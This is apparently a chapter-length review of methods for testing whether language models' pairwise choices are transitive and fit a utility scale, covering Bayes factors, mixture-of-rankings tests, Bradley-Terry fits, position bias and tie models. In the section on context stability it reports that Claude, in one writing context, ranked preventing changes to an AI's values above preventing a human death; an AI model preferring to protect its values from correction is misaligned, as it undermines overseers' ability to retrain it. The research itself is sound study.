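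Researchers studying human choices long disputed this step. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky offered students five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected some people to choose by the prize when the chances were nearly equal and by the chance when they were further apart. This rule, a lexicographic semiorder, can produce a cycle. From 18 volunteers, he picked eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices, and each chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs. Tversky concluded that people could violate weak stochastic transitivity.

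In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. Standard significance tests assume that the best-fitting probabilities lie inside the permitted region, but when the observed proportions break an inequality, the best fit lies on the region's boundary. With the correct distribution, only one student's violation was significant. A 2005 Bayesian analysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson supported Tversky's conclusion, although Regenwetter and colleagues object that it left out the mixture hypothesis.

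Regenwetter and colleagues tested that hypothesis. The choices of six of Tversky's eight students fell outside the region that mixtures of rankings allow, but the departure was statistically significant for only one student. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening them first, and added two new sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, 18 fell outside the region, two of them significantly, both from the same person. At the 5% level, chance could produce two or three significant results even if a mixture described everyone.

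The same experiment confirms that the number of cycles is a bad guide to whether choices fit the mixture hypothesis. For each set of gambles, each participant's answers gave 200 triads, ten in each of 20 rounds. One participant produced 49 cycles on a set and still fitted the hypothesis perfectly, while the participant who failed the test produced only 29 on one of the two sets involved.

For a language model, the researcher can use a Bayes factor, which measures how much the answers support one hypothesis over another. The calculation starts by treating every combination of choice probabilities as equally likely. A hypothesis permits a certain share of these combinations. After taking the answers into account, the researcher recalculates the probability that the true combination is among the permitted ones. The Bayes factor in favour of the hypothesis, against a model with no restrictions,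 is

(the probability after the answers that the hypothesis holds) / (the share of combinations it permits).

With five items, weak stochastic transitivity permits about 12% of all combinations, and the mixture hypothesis about 5%. Even if the answers leave no doubt that the hypothesis holds, the Bayes factor can't exceed the reciprocal of that share, which is about 8.5 (1/0.117) for weak stochastic transitivity and about 20 for the mixture. By a common convention, a Bayes factor above 3.16 is "substantial" support and one below 0.316 is substantial evidence against. Three or four items are therefore too few to provide substantial support for weak stochastic transitivity. With three, it permits three quarters of the combinations, so the maximum is 1.33, and with four the maximum is 2.67.

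When the researcher can read exact probabilities from the model, there is no sampling error to allow for. Checking weak stochastic transitivity then takes one pass through the triads. For the mixture hypothesis, the researcher can find the weights on the rankings with a linear program, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It looks for weights that

- are zero or positive,
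- add up to 1, and
- reproduce the choice probability of every pair.

With seven items, the program has 5,040 unknown weights and 21 probabilities to match. For their longer lists, Chawla and colleagues instead fitted a small number of rankings to the choices of open-weight models.

### Gambles and the Llama models

Song and colleagues gave Tversky's task to ten language models from Meta, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Six were versions of Llama 2 and four were versions of Llama 3. Half were base models, which had only learned to continue text, and half were chat or "instruct" versions, which Meta had trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions.

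The experiment used five sets of five gambles. Three of the sets were based on Tversky's study and two came from a 2014 study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. Each set has ten pairs, which Song and colleagues presented in both orders. They wrote every question in six formats, giving the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with the word "dollars", or with a dollar sign. They repeated each question with ten random seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random draws. This makes 10 × 5 × 20 × 6 × 10 = 60,000 trials. The appendix lists one seed twice, so if the program used the list as printed, a tenth of the answers were copies.

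Base models tend to ramble when asked a question. In an early trial, one chose Gamble 1, then Gamble 2, then neither. So Song and colleagues started each reply with "I choose Gamble" and let the model add a single token.

Each combination of model, gamble set and format had one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture hypothesis, 600 in total. Only 11 fell below 0.316. Ten of these were failures of the mixture hypothesis and one of weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11, and the rest also came from chat or instruct models. Six of the 11 came from questions that used percentages and dollar signs, although the format doesn't change what the gambles are worth.

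Song and colleagues conclude that the models generally satisfied transitivity. But they counted a result as a failure only if its Bayes factor was below 0.316, so the other 589 include any inconclusive results. A model could also pass without preferring either gamble in any pair, because they pooled the ten answers in one order with the ten in the other. A model that always picked whichever gamble was labeled Gamble 1 would therefore pick each gamble in every pair ten times out of 20.

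The Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would then be exactly 1, because even splits give no evidence about which option in each pair has the true majority. For the mixture hypothesis it would be about 19, close to the maximum, because a 50–50 split in every pair lies in the middle of the region that mixtures allow. A model that followed one ranking in all 200 answers would have a lower Bayes factor for the mixture hypothesis, because its choice probabilities would lie at a corner of that region and much of the remaining uncertainty would fall outside it. Its Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity would be 8.5, the maximum.

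The mixture hypothesis usually had more support than weak stochastic transitivity for every model except Llama 3 70B Instruct. The models may have switched between rankings, but position bias or near-random answers would lead to the same result. Song and colleagues suggest that further training made the chat and instruct models more variable, which would explain why no base model failed. It's also possible that position bias or near-random answers left the base models' choices so close to even splits that they showed no clear preferences that could contradict each other, while the trained models' preferences were clear enough to fail. The share of pairs with the same winner in both orders would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

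The models are also old. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. Wasson and colleagues list a retitled version of the paper, *Benchmarking choice consistency in large language models*, as in press at *Computational Brain & Behavior*.

### Moral violations and newer models

Wasson and colleagues, who include the three researchers from the Llama study, tested five newer models without reasoning between January and April 2026: GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They kept results from the two orders separate.

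The models had to pick the worse of two moral violations. These came from a published collection of sentences, each describing a violation of one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one sentence, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, which violates physical care. In another, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans, which violates loyalty. Wasson and colleagues arranged the sentences in six blocks, from most to least severe by human ratings, with one sentence per principle in each block.

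Wasson and colleagues calculated choice probabilities from the probabilities of the first token. Each block has 21 pairs, so five models, six blocks and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. They tested each set against weak stochastic transitivity, the 90% bar and the mixture hypothesis. The table shows how many of each model's 12 sets passed each test.

| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | 90% bar | Mixture of rankings |
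|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Wasson and colleagues describe the structure in these choices as partial and unstable. Violations of weak stochastic transitivity look rarer if we count triads instead of whole sets. Each set has 35 triads, and one cyclic triad is enough for the set to fail. Of the 24 sets that failed, 15 had exactly one cycle, so reversing one majority out of 21 would have given a ranking. Across all 60 sets, the paper lists 39 cyclic triads out of 2,100, or 1.9%. The two studies' findings are closer than their summaries suggest, because Jev's 80 responses had cycles in 0.8% of triads and would also fail a test that requires a perfect ranking.

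Some of the cycles seem to be more than noise. In the second block, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had one cycle, and it involved the same three sentences in both models and both orders. In one sentence, a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech. In another, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and in the third, a former US general says he would never buy an American product. Position bias is unlikely to have caused the cycle, because it appears in both orders. The majorities behind it could still be very narrow, since with exact probabilities even a 50.1% majority counts.

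A related problem is that the mixture test can reject a model that almost always follows one ranking. Suppose a model chooses x over y with probability 0.99, y over z with probability 0.99, and x over z with probability 0.97. It almost always follows the ranking xyz, but 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.97 = 1.01, which exceeds the triangle inequality's limit of 1. A mixture would need the last probability to be at least 0.98. Changing each of the three probabilities by about 0.0033 would be enough to pass, so the result depends on the linear program's error tolerance. Wasson and colleagues report using a tolerance but leave its value blank in their preprint.

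This may matter for the 13 out of 60. At least three of the eight sets that met the 90% bar, two from GPT-5.2 and one from Llama 4, failed the mixture test. In each of these sets, changing every probability by 0.1 or less would produce a perfectly consistent ranking. A researcher can report the smallest tolerance at which a set passes instead of whether it passes at one tolerance. A slightly different linear program can calculate this value.

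### Reversing the order

Each model received each block in both orders, which gives 30 comparisons between orders. In eight of them, the model satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in one order but not in the other. In 26, reversing the order changed the ranking or the list of cycles.

The figure of 26 doesn't separate small changes from large ones. In 14 of the 30 comparisons, the choices fitted a ranking in both orders, so it's possible to count how many of the 21 pairs changed places.

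| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 and 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave nearly the same ranking in both orders, while the rankings from Gemini, Grok and Llama 4 almost reversed. When a pair's ranking reverses after the options are swapped, the model has picked the same position both times. So in these five blocks, position decided nearly all of those three models' choices.

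Those choices still passed the test for a single ranking. In the first block with the order reversed, Grok passed all three tests, the only time it did so. In the original order, it ranked 20 of the 21 pairs the opposite way.

For example, a model might always pick the first option. If the researcher lists the seven principles in some sequence and always presents the earlier one first, the model appears to rank them in that sequence with complete certainty, and it passes all three tests. If the researcher reverses the order within each pair, the model passes again with the opposite ranking. Pooling the two orders would instead make every pair an even split.

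Both designs need a direct comparison of the two orders. A researcher can require the same ranking in both, but this is strict because a moderate position bias can flip a close pair even when the model has a real preference. A less strict approach is to average the log-odds from the two orders, test the result, and report how many pairs have the same winner in both. If only a few do, passing the test is very weak evidence that the model's choices fit a single ranking.

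### Averaging over sets

Wasson and colleagues also averaged the 12 choice probabilities for each pair of principles, across the six blocks and both orders, and ran the tests again. The averages of four models now satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture hypothesis. Gemini was one of them, although none of its 12 separate sets had passed the mixture test. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, and they mostly agreed on the order in between. The exception was Llama 4, whose averages contained 11 cycles, more than twice as many as any of its separate sets.

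Averaging a model's choices across wordings can turn failures of the mixture test into a pass, but it can't turn passes into a failure. This is because the set of choice probabilities that mixtures allow is convex, meaning that the average of any points in the set is also in the set. For example, a model that always follows the cycle x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ x under one wording and the opposite cycle under another fails both times, but its average is an even split on every pair, which passes.

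Averaging choice probabilities across sets can hide violations of weak stochastic transitivity or create them. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, a model chooses x over y, y over z, and x over z with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. The first set fits the ranking xyz and the second fits yzx. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z, and z to x.

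Wasson and colleagues call the shared ranking an artefact of averaging. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matches none of the 12 separate sets. They write the same of GPT-5.2, but its averaged ranking matches the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

A ranking of averages can also contain real information even if no single set matches it. Here, that information may be about the sentences rather than the principles. Human severity ratings, averaged over the six blocks, put the principles in the order physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty. The averaged ranking that GPT-5.2 and Gemini share agrees with this order on 18 of the 21 pairs, so the models may just have found the more severe sentences worse, as people did. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that severity could affect the rankings, since it was not equal within the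 blocks.

A researcher who wants utilities for particular outcomes should therefore test the choices about those outcomes before averaging them with others. To rank broad categories, it makes sense to average over many examples, but the examples in each category need to be equally severe. Even then, the result doesn't show that the model would follow the ranking in any particular case.

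## Fitting a utility scale and judging the fit

Most studies of language models' preferences fit one utility per item to some of the choices, then check how well those utilities predict the held-out pairs, instead of testing for a perfect ranking. This measures how much of a model's behaviour a single scale explains, so one cycle among thousands of triads doesn't decide the result.

### A fit with three items

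Suppose a language model compares a bicycle, a parrot and a kettle in pairs, and answers 30 times for each pair, 15 in each order. It picks the bicycle over the parrot 22 times, 13 when the bicycle comes first and 9 when it comes second. It also picks the parrot over the kettle and the bicycle over the kettle 22 times each.

A Bradley-Terry fit looks for the utilities that make these answers most probable. If the language model picks x over y in w of n answers, the pair adds

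w ln P(x,y) + (n − w) ln(1 − P(x,y))

to the log-likelihood, and the fit maximises the sum over all pairs. Raising an item's utility slightly changes this sum at a rate equal to the item's observed wins minus its predicted wins. At the maximum, the two are therefore equal for every item. The program raises the utility of any item that has won more often than predicted, lowers the others, and repeats until the totals match.

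Here the bicycle has 44 wins, the parrot 30 and the kettle 16. Utilities of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 reproduce those totals because they give odds of 2 to 1 for the bicycle over the parrot, 2 to 1 for the parrot over the kettle, and 4 to 1 for the bicycle over the kettle.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first item | Predicted with equal utilities | Predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle and parrot | 22 | 15 | 20 |
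| Parrot and kettle | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| Bicycle and kettle | 22 | 15 | 24 |

The totals match but the individual pairs don't, because no Bradley-Terry model can have three equal majorities in a chain like this. The log-likelihood is −62.4 with equal utilities, −53.2 with the fitted ones, and −52.2 if each pair can have any probability. Twice the difference between the last two is 2.0. Sampling noise alone would produce a value at least that large about 16% of the time, so these answers are compatible with a Bradley-Terry scale.

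To test the fit, the researcher can leave out the comparison between the bicycle and the kettle and fit the utilities to the other two pairs. Each of those pairs has odds of 22 to 8, or 2.75 to 1, so the predicted odds for the missing pair are 2.75², or about 7.6 to 1. The language model should therefore pick the bicycle 88% of the time, but it picked it 73% of the time. Held-out accuracy, the usual measure, still counts this prediction as a success because it is based only on whether the utilities predict the right winner.

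Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, assume that comparisons link every item to every other, directly or through other items. Otherwise the data can't place separate groups on the same scale. They also make the scores average zero, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the fit.

Very consistent answers can also leave an item with no best-fitting finite utility. If the bicycle had won all 60 of its comparisons, raising its utility would always improve the likelihood. Fitting programs avoid this by penalising large values or stopping early, but then the spacing of the utilities partly depends on the program's settings.

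### Mazeika and colleagues' results

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, to the choices of 18 open-source and five proprietary models. The appendix lists 33 models that they used for most experiments. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, and the most capable included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

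The researchers sampled answers to adaptively chosen pairs at temperature 1, averaged over both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each outcome. They compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and found three trends:

- More capable models were more decisive, meaning that they chose between outcomes with higher average confidence.
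- The probability that a randomly chosen triad formed a cycle fell sharply with scale, to below 1% in the largest models.
- The fitted utilities predicted the winners of held-out pairs more accurately as scale increased.

The stability checks mainly used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The questions were asked in seven languages, including English, and with different phrasing, option labels, punctuation and capitalisation. They were also asked after long software-engineering logs. The utilities from these versions were highly correlated. Changing the temperature hardly affected the mean utilities either (r > 0.99), although GPT-4o's were more sensitive to the number of answers per prompt.

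For comparison, the researchers also correlated the fitted utilities with randomly generated ones. Exceeding this baseline shows very little, because utilities from two versions of a prompt would do so even if they matched only on easy cases, such as ranking receiving a kayak above an asteroid strike. As in the comparison of option orders in *JEV versus LLMs*, the correlation can be high even when many close pairs are reversed.

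### What the three measures establish

Completeness permits ties, so a chooser who is indifferent between every two items has complete preferences but the lowest possible decisiveness. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless call decisiveness one proxy for completeness. Decisiveness also can't reveal a preferential gap, because the prompt forces a choice. Mahajan and colleagues found that models often gave neutral answers when the prompt allowed them.

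Mazeika and colleagues say that decisive answers could still be "random arrangements", so they also measured cycles. If decisive answers had no order behind them, a quarter of all triads would form cycles. The rate for the largest models is below 1%, so some overall ordering must guide their choices.

However, the three trends are not independent evidence, because less noise around an unchanged ranking would produce all of them. If a model follows one ranking with the same probability in every pair, raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the model more decisive, makes its choices easier to predict, and reduces cycles among its single answers from 24% to 1%.

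A language model can also have a low cycle rate and a high accuracy without ranking similar outcomes. Suppose it sorts 500 outcomes into five classes of 100, from terrible to wonderful, and always prefers an outcome from a better class. Within each class, its answer for each pair is fixed but arbitrary, as if decided once by a separate coin flip.

About 80% of pairs contain items from different classes, and a utility scale predicts all of these correctly. It predicts half of the remaining pairs correctly by chance, so its held-out accuracy is about 90%. A cycle can occur only among three items from the same class. Such triads make up 3.9% of all triads, and a quarter of them are cyclic, which gives a cycle rate of 0.98%. The language model is perfectly decisive, yet its utilities don't reliably predict its choice between any two items in the same class. With ten classes of 50, accuracy rises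 to 95% and the cycle rate falls to 0.24%.

The largest models may well do better than this on close pairs, but overall accuracy and cycle rate can't show it. Adaptive sampling favours close pairs, so testing on held-out pairs from that sample is harder than testing on random ones, and results from the two designs aren't comparable.

### Fits to newer models

Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus. They fitted separate scales for four subjects, with 136 to 168 outcomes in each, and held out a random 5% of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 100% across the 28 fits. It averaged 98.6% for religions, 93.7% for animals, 93.4% for countries and 92.1% for government policies.

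In the first three subjects, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so many pairs were easy. The religion outcomes, for instance, ranged from saving one person to 1,000. GPT-5.4 mini's three highest utilities were 2.21 for saving 1,000 atheists, 2.15 for 1,000 Jewish people and 2.11 for 1,000 Buddhists, while saving one Christian scored −2.17. A scale that mostly tracked the number of lives would predict most of these choices. A claim that the language model values one religion's followers above another's depends on the small differences among the highest utilities, which have little effect on the scale's accuracy.

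The policies had no such numbers, and 92.1% is still far above chance. But the list of policies also had wide gaps. A national ban on abortion ranked near the bottom for every model the paper illustrates, and popular social programmes ranked near the top.

Zhou and Ackerman asked their questions at temperature zero, so each pair tends to produce one of only three results: one item wins in both orders, the other wins in both, or they split. These results are enough to fit a ranking, but the spacing of the utilities has to be estimated from how wins and splits are distributed across many pairs.

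*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) also applied the method, collecting ten answers for each of the 10,296 pairs among 144 scenarios and measuring coherence by the accuracy of the fitted preferences. The evidence for coherence may be weaker when models make choices in realistic tasks than when they state preferences between descriptions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in such choices.

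### Accuracy on close pairs

Held-out accuracy is much more informative when researchers report it separately for pairs with small, medium and large differences in fitted utility. In the example with five classes, this would show near-perfect accuracy for pairs from different classes and chance accuracy for pairs from the same class.

Accuracy on close pairs can't reach 100% even if the scale is right, because the observed winner depends partly on chance. With 20 answers per pair and true Bradley-Terry utilities, the item with the higher utility wins the majority in about 67% of pairs that are 0.2 apart, 81% of pairs that are 0.4 apart, and 98% of pairs that are 1 apart, counting ties as half. An accuracy of 80% is therefore about as high as can be expected for pairs 0.4 apart, but poor for pairs 1 apart.

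The fitted utilities contain errors too, which lowers the attainable accuracy further. To allow for this, the researcher can simulate answers from the fitted scale, with the same pairs and the same number of answers, then refit the scale to them and recalculate the accuracy. If accuracy on the real answers is well below accuracy on the simulated ones, a single scale doesn't explain the choices. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* uses a related technique to measure uncertainty, refitting the utilities to each of 1,000 random resamples of the items.

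The fit should be scored on its predicted probabilities as well as its predicted winners. In the three-item example, the predicted winner between the bicycle and the kettle was right, but the predicted probability was off by 15 percentage points. Mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and observed probabilities, measures this kind of error.

### Comparing one scale with several

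A utility scale with a good fit score may still miss patterns that a richer model would predict. Chawla and colleagues tested for this with seven open-weight AI models on four tasks: choosing the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should kill.

They first measured how far the choice probabilities violated strong stochastic transitivity and compared these violations with those in simulated choices that satisfied the condition. In nearly all cases, the violations were significantly larger than sampling noise could explain. Repeating the test within each wording and order gave the same result.

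They then divided the pairs into five groups. In each round, they fitted their models to four groups and predicted the fifth. They compared three models:

1. An ordinary Bradley-Terry scale.
2. A Bradley-Terry scale in which the language model flips a fair coin with probability α, so that P(x,y) = α/2 + (1 − α)/(1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y)))).
3. A mixture of up to five such scales, with a probability of using each one.

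The mixture matched or beat both single scales in most cases. The researchers tested it on pairs they had not used to fit it, so its extra parameters alone don't explain the advantage. The gains were largest for half-lives and the runaway car, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

A mixture that predicts better doesn't necessarily mean that a language model has several value systems. On the city question, two of the scales fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population, while its main scale ranked it 41st of the 50 cities. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular facts. They also acknowledge that correlated noise could look like several scales and that they have no independent evidence for the scales they found.

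The paper's explanation of where the mixture helps is also incomplete. It says the advantage was small for cities and jokes because a single scale was nearly enough. But it also estimates the equivalent of more than 1.5 scales for five of the seven models on jokes, and more than 2 for four of the seven on cities.

The comparison also leaves out the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. That model allows items to have unequal variances, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity and might predict some of the choices that an ordinary Bradley-Terry scale misses. Including it would show whether several rankings are necessary or whether some items are just noisier than others. Ameli and colleagues describe another model, in which the random parts of the scores can be correlated between items.

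### Whether the scale stays the same

A scale that fits well under one prompt may change under another. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this with prompts that differed in form or contained irrelevant text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the task around the choice. Five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between outcomes in a plain prompt or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The researchers reduced the list to 50 outcomes, asked about every pair 20 times in each context, and let the models reason before answering.

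The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But on average across the models, 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. Outcomes involving human lives, animal welfare and the AI's own preservation were among the least stable. In the school essay, Claude ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, compared with two in the video script and none in the other three contexts.

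Trhlik and colleagues also studied how the ratio of two outcomes' utilities varied across five contexts, with "no change" set at zero. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Part of this variation must be noise, because the largest of five noisy estimates would exceed the smallest even if the true ratio were the same in every context. Ratios also become very unstable when a utility is close to zero. Repeating the fit within one context would show how much of the variation is due to context.

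The researchers ran a control of this kind in a separate experiment on how models rank countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the temperature. Context therefore seems to have a real effect, but the cause is uncertain. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects the user to want in the post, and Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate this from a change in the model's preferences.

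### The dispute over emergent values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large language models have "value systems" that emerge with scale and are more than repeated biases from the training data. Besides the three trends, they cite results from linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the directly fitted utilities did.

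This shows that the network contains the information needed to rank the outcomes. A network that had learned how good or bad people consider each outcome would also contain that information. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models' utilities resemble one another because the models share training data, but argue that utilities have far more structure than simple biases.

The same procedure can also fit utilities to the answers a model gives while playing a character. When the researchers told a model to answer as various US politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those as Sanders and as Donald Trump at 0.13. A utility scale therefore describes the model's answers under a particular prompt, and attributing it to the underlying model requires further evidence.

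Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) criticize forced choice in *Randomness, Not Representation*, reporting that high-level findings from Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate when a language model could say it was indifferent. Mazeika and colleagues had already partly answered this criticism by arguing that averaging over the orders in which options are presented records indifference as an even split. They also warn that a model asked outright may deny a preference that its choices reveal. A neutral answer about whose life matters more could be sincere indifference or a trained response, and offering a neutral option doesn't show which.

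Another criticism is that a utility function is easy to fit and proves little unless it extends to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three stronger and three weaker versions of each, making seven-step ladders. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5. They then compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and counted how often the win rate rose or stayed the same at every step of a ladder.

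| Model | Ladders with no fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated models' coherence, and that coherence does not rise with capability. The first conclusion depends on how strict the test is. A single fall in the six steps is enough to fail. If falls were independent, a pass rate of 41.3% would mean that about one step in seven was a fall, and a pass rate of 74.3% would mean about one in twenty.

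A fall in win rate also need not reverse a preference. Ajayi and colleagues describe a failure as preferring A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. Their test also fails a model if strengthening a statement lowers its win rate from 50% to 48%, even though such a fall is compatible with a single ranking. If the model prefers the stronger version of a statement to the weaker one, strong stochastic transitivity requires the stronger version to do at least as well against everything else. The test therefore checks a condition that the Bradley-Terry model must meet but Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model can violate.

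Ajayi and colleagues tested both closed and open-weight models at several scales. But the GPT-5.4 models in the table are all recent, while Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to the best of 2024. Coherence could rise over that range and then level off. Reasoning made a larger difference than size in the GPT-5.4 family, and neither Mazeika and colleagues, in their standard prompt, nor Zhou and Ackerman let the models reason before answering.

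The high accuracies and the failures on the ladders are compatible. Random pairs from a varied list are mostly far apart, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design. A language model that ranks widely separated options consistently but close ones unreliably would produce both results.

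## Testing whether indifference follows a threshold

A model that ranks options reliably only when they are far apart in value may have a threshold of indifference. Testing for one requires recording whether the model prefers x, prefers y, or has no preference. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested directly whether a language model's choices form a semiorder. The tools for such a test exist, and some existing data would suit them.

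### Two records of five gifts

Suppose a model compares five gifts and can answer "no preference". Each entry in the table shows how the model compares the gift in the row with the gift in the column.

| | Parrot | Kettle | Umbrella | Scarf | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | ≻ | ≻ | ≻ | ≻ | 2.3 |
| Parrot | | ∼ | ≻ | ≻ | 1.2 |
| Kettle | | | ∼ | ≻ | 1.1 |
| Umbrella | | | | ∼ | 0.1 |
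| Scarf | | | | | 0 |

The researcher first checks whether the preferences in the ten triads form a weak order. They do not, because the parrot ties with the kettle and the kettle ties with the umbrella, but the model prefers the parrot to the umbrella. The preferences among the kettle, umbrella and scarf violate the weak order in the same way.

The next step is to search the five sets of four gifts for the 2+2 and 3+1 patterns. Neither appears, so the record is a semiorder. The shortest-path procedure then gives the utilities in the last column, with a threshold of 1. The kettle and the umbrella, which tie, have utilities exactly 1 apart. Whenever one gift is preferred to another, its utility is at least 1.1 higher.

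Now suppose that the model has no preference between the bicycle and the kettle, and its other nine answers stay the same.

| | Parrot | Kettle | Umbrella | Scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | ≻ | ∼ | ≻ | ≻ |
| Parrot | | ∼ | ≻ | ≻ |
| Kettle | | | ∼ | ≻ |
| Umbrella | | | | ∼ |

This record fails both tests. The model prefers the bicycle to the parrot and the parrot to the umbrella, but the kettle ties with all three, which is the 3+1 pattern. No utilities with a fixed threshold can fit these answers. An interval order can still fit them if the kettle has a wide interval.

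When a record fails, the researcher can count the fewest answers that would have to change for it to pass. The record with the 3+1 pattern is one change away from a semiorder and two away from a weak order. Any of four single changes would make it a semiorder: a preference for the bicycle over the kettle, a preference for the kettle over the umbrella, a tie between the bicycle and the parrot, or a tie between the parrot and the umbrella. The count therefore doesn't identify a mistaken answer, but the possible changes show which pairs are worth asking about again.

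For longer lists, a computer can find the smallest number of changes with an integer program, a system of inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pair gets three yes-or-no variables, one for each possible answer, and exactly one must be "yes". The inequality for an answer applies only if its variable is "yes". The program minimises the number of pairs whose answer differs from the record. Counting forbidden patterns that have no pairs in common gives a quick lower bound. If a record contains ten such patterns, at least ten answers must change.

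A researcher should compare the result with what chance would produce with the same number of ties. Three ties and seven preferences can be arranged among the ten pairs of five gifts in 15,360 ways. Of these, 420 are semiorders, or about one in 37, and 60 of those semiorders are also weak orders.

The failures among triads are also informative. A triad has 27 possible records, of which 13 are weak orders. The other 14 are of three kinds:

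- In six, x ties with y and y ties with z, but x beats z. A threshold permits these.
- In six, x beats y and y beats z, but x ties with z. A threshold rules these out.
- Two are cycles, which a threshold also rules out.

A total count of violations doesn't separate those that a threshold permits from those it rules out. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives and could call two of them equally important. About 60% of the students had no violations, and the average rate was 4%, but the count combines all 14 patterns of answers that violate transitivity. If most of the violations were ones that a threshold permits, the students' answers could be close to a semiorder even where they weren't a weak order.

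### Models that include ties

A model may answer "no preference" to a question on one occasion and pick an item on another. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, extends the Bradley-Terry model to such answers. Each comparison starts with the difference in utility, d = u(x) − u(y), and adds random noise. If the result is above a threshold η, the chooser picks x. If it is below −η, the chooser picks y, and anything between the two is a tie. The probabilities are

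P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − d)), P(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(η + d)), and P(tie) = 1 − P(x) − P(y).

Researchers often write the model with ν = e^η. If two items have equal utilities and ν = 2, then P(x) and P(y) are both 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for indifference. The threshold applies to the noisy difference, so even two identical items get a definite answer two thirds of the time.

Davidson's model, from 1970, doesn't compare a noisy difference with a threshold. It gives the three answers the weights

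e^u(x) for x, e^u(y) for y, and ν√(e^u(x) × e^u(y)) for a tie,

and divides each weight by their sum. With ν = 1, equal items again give one third to each outcome. The two models diverge as the items move apart. The table gives the probabilities of picking the better item, picking the worse item, and reporting no preference.

| Difference in utility | Rao-Kupper, ν = 2 | Davidson, ν = 1 |
|---|---|---|
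| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 1.39 | 67%, 11%, 22% | 57%, 14%, 29% |
| 2.77 | 89%, 3%, 8% | 76%, 5%, 19% |

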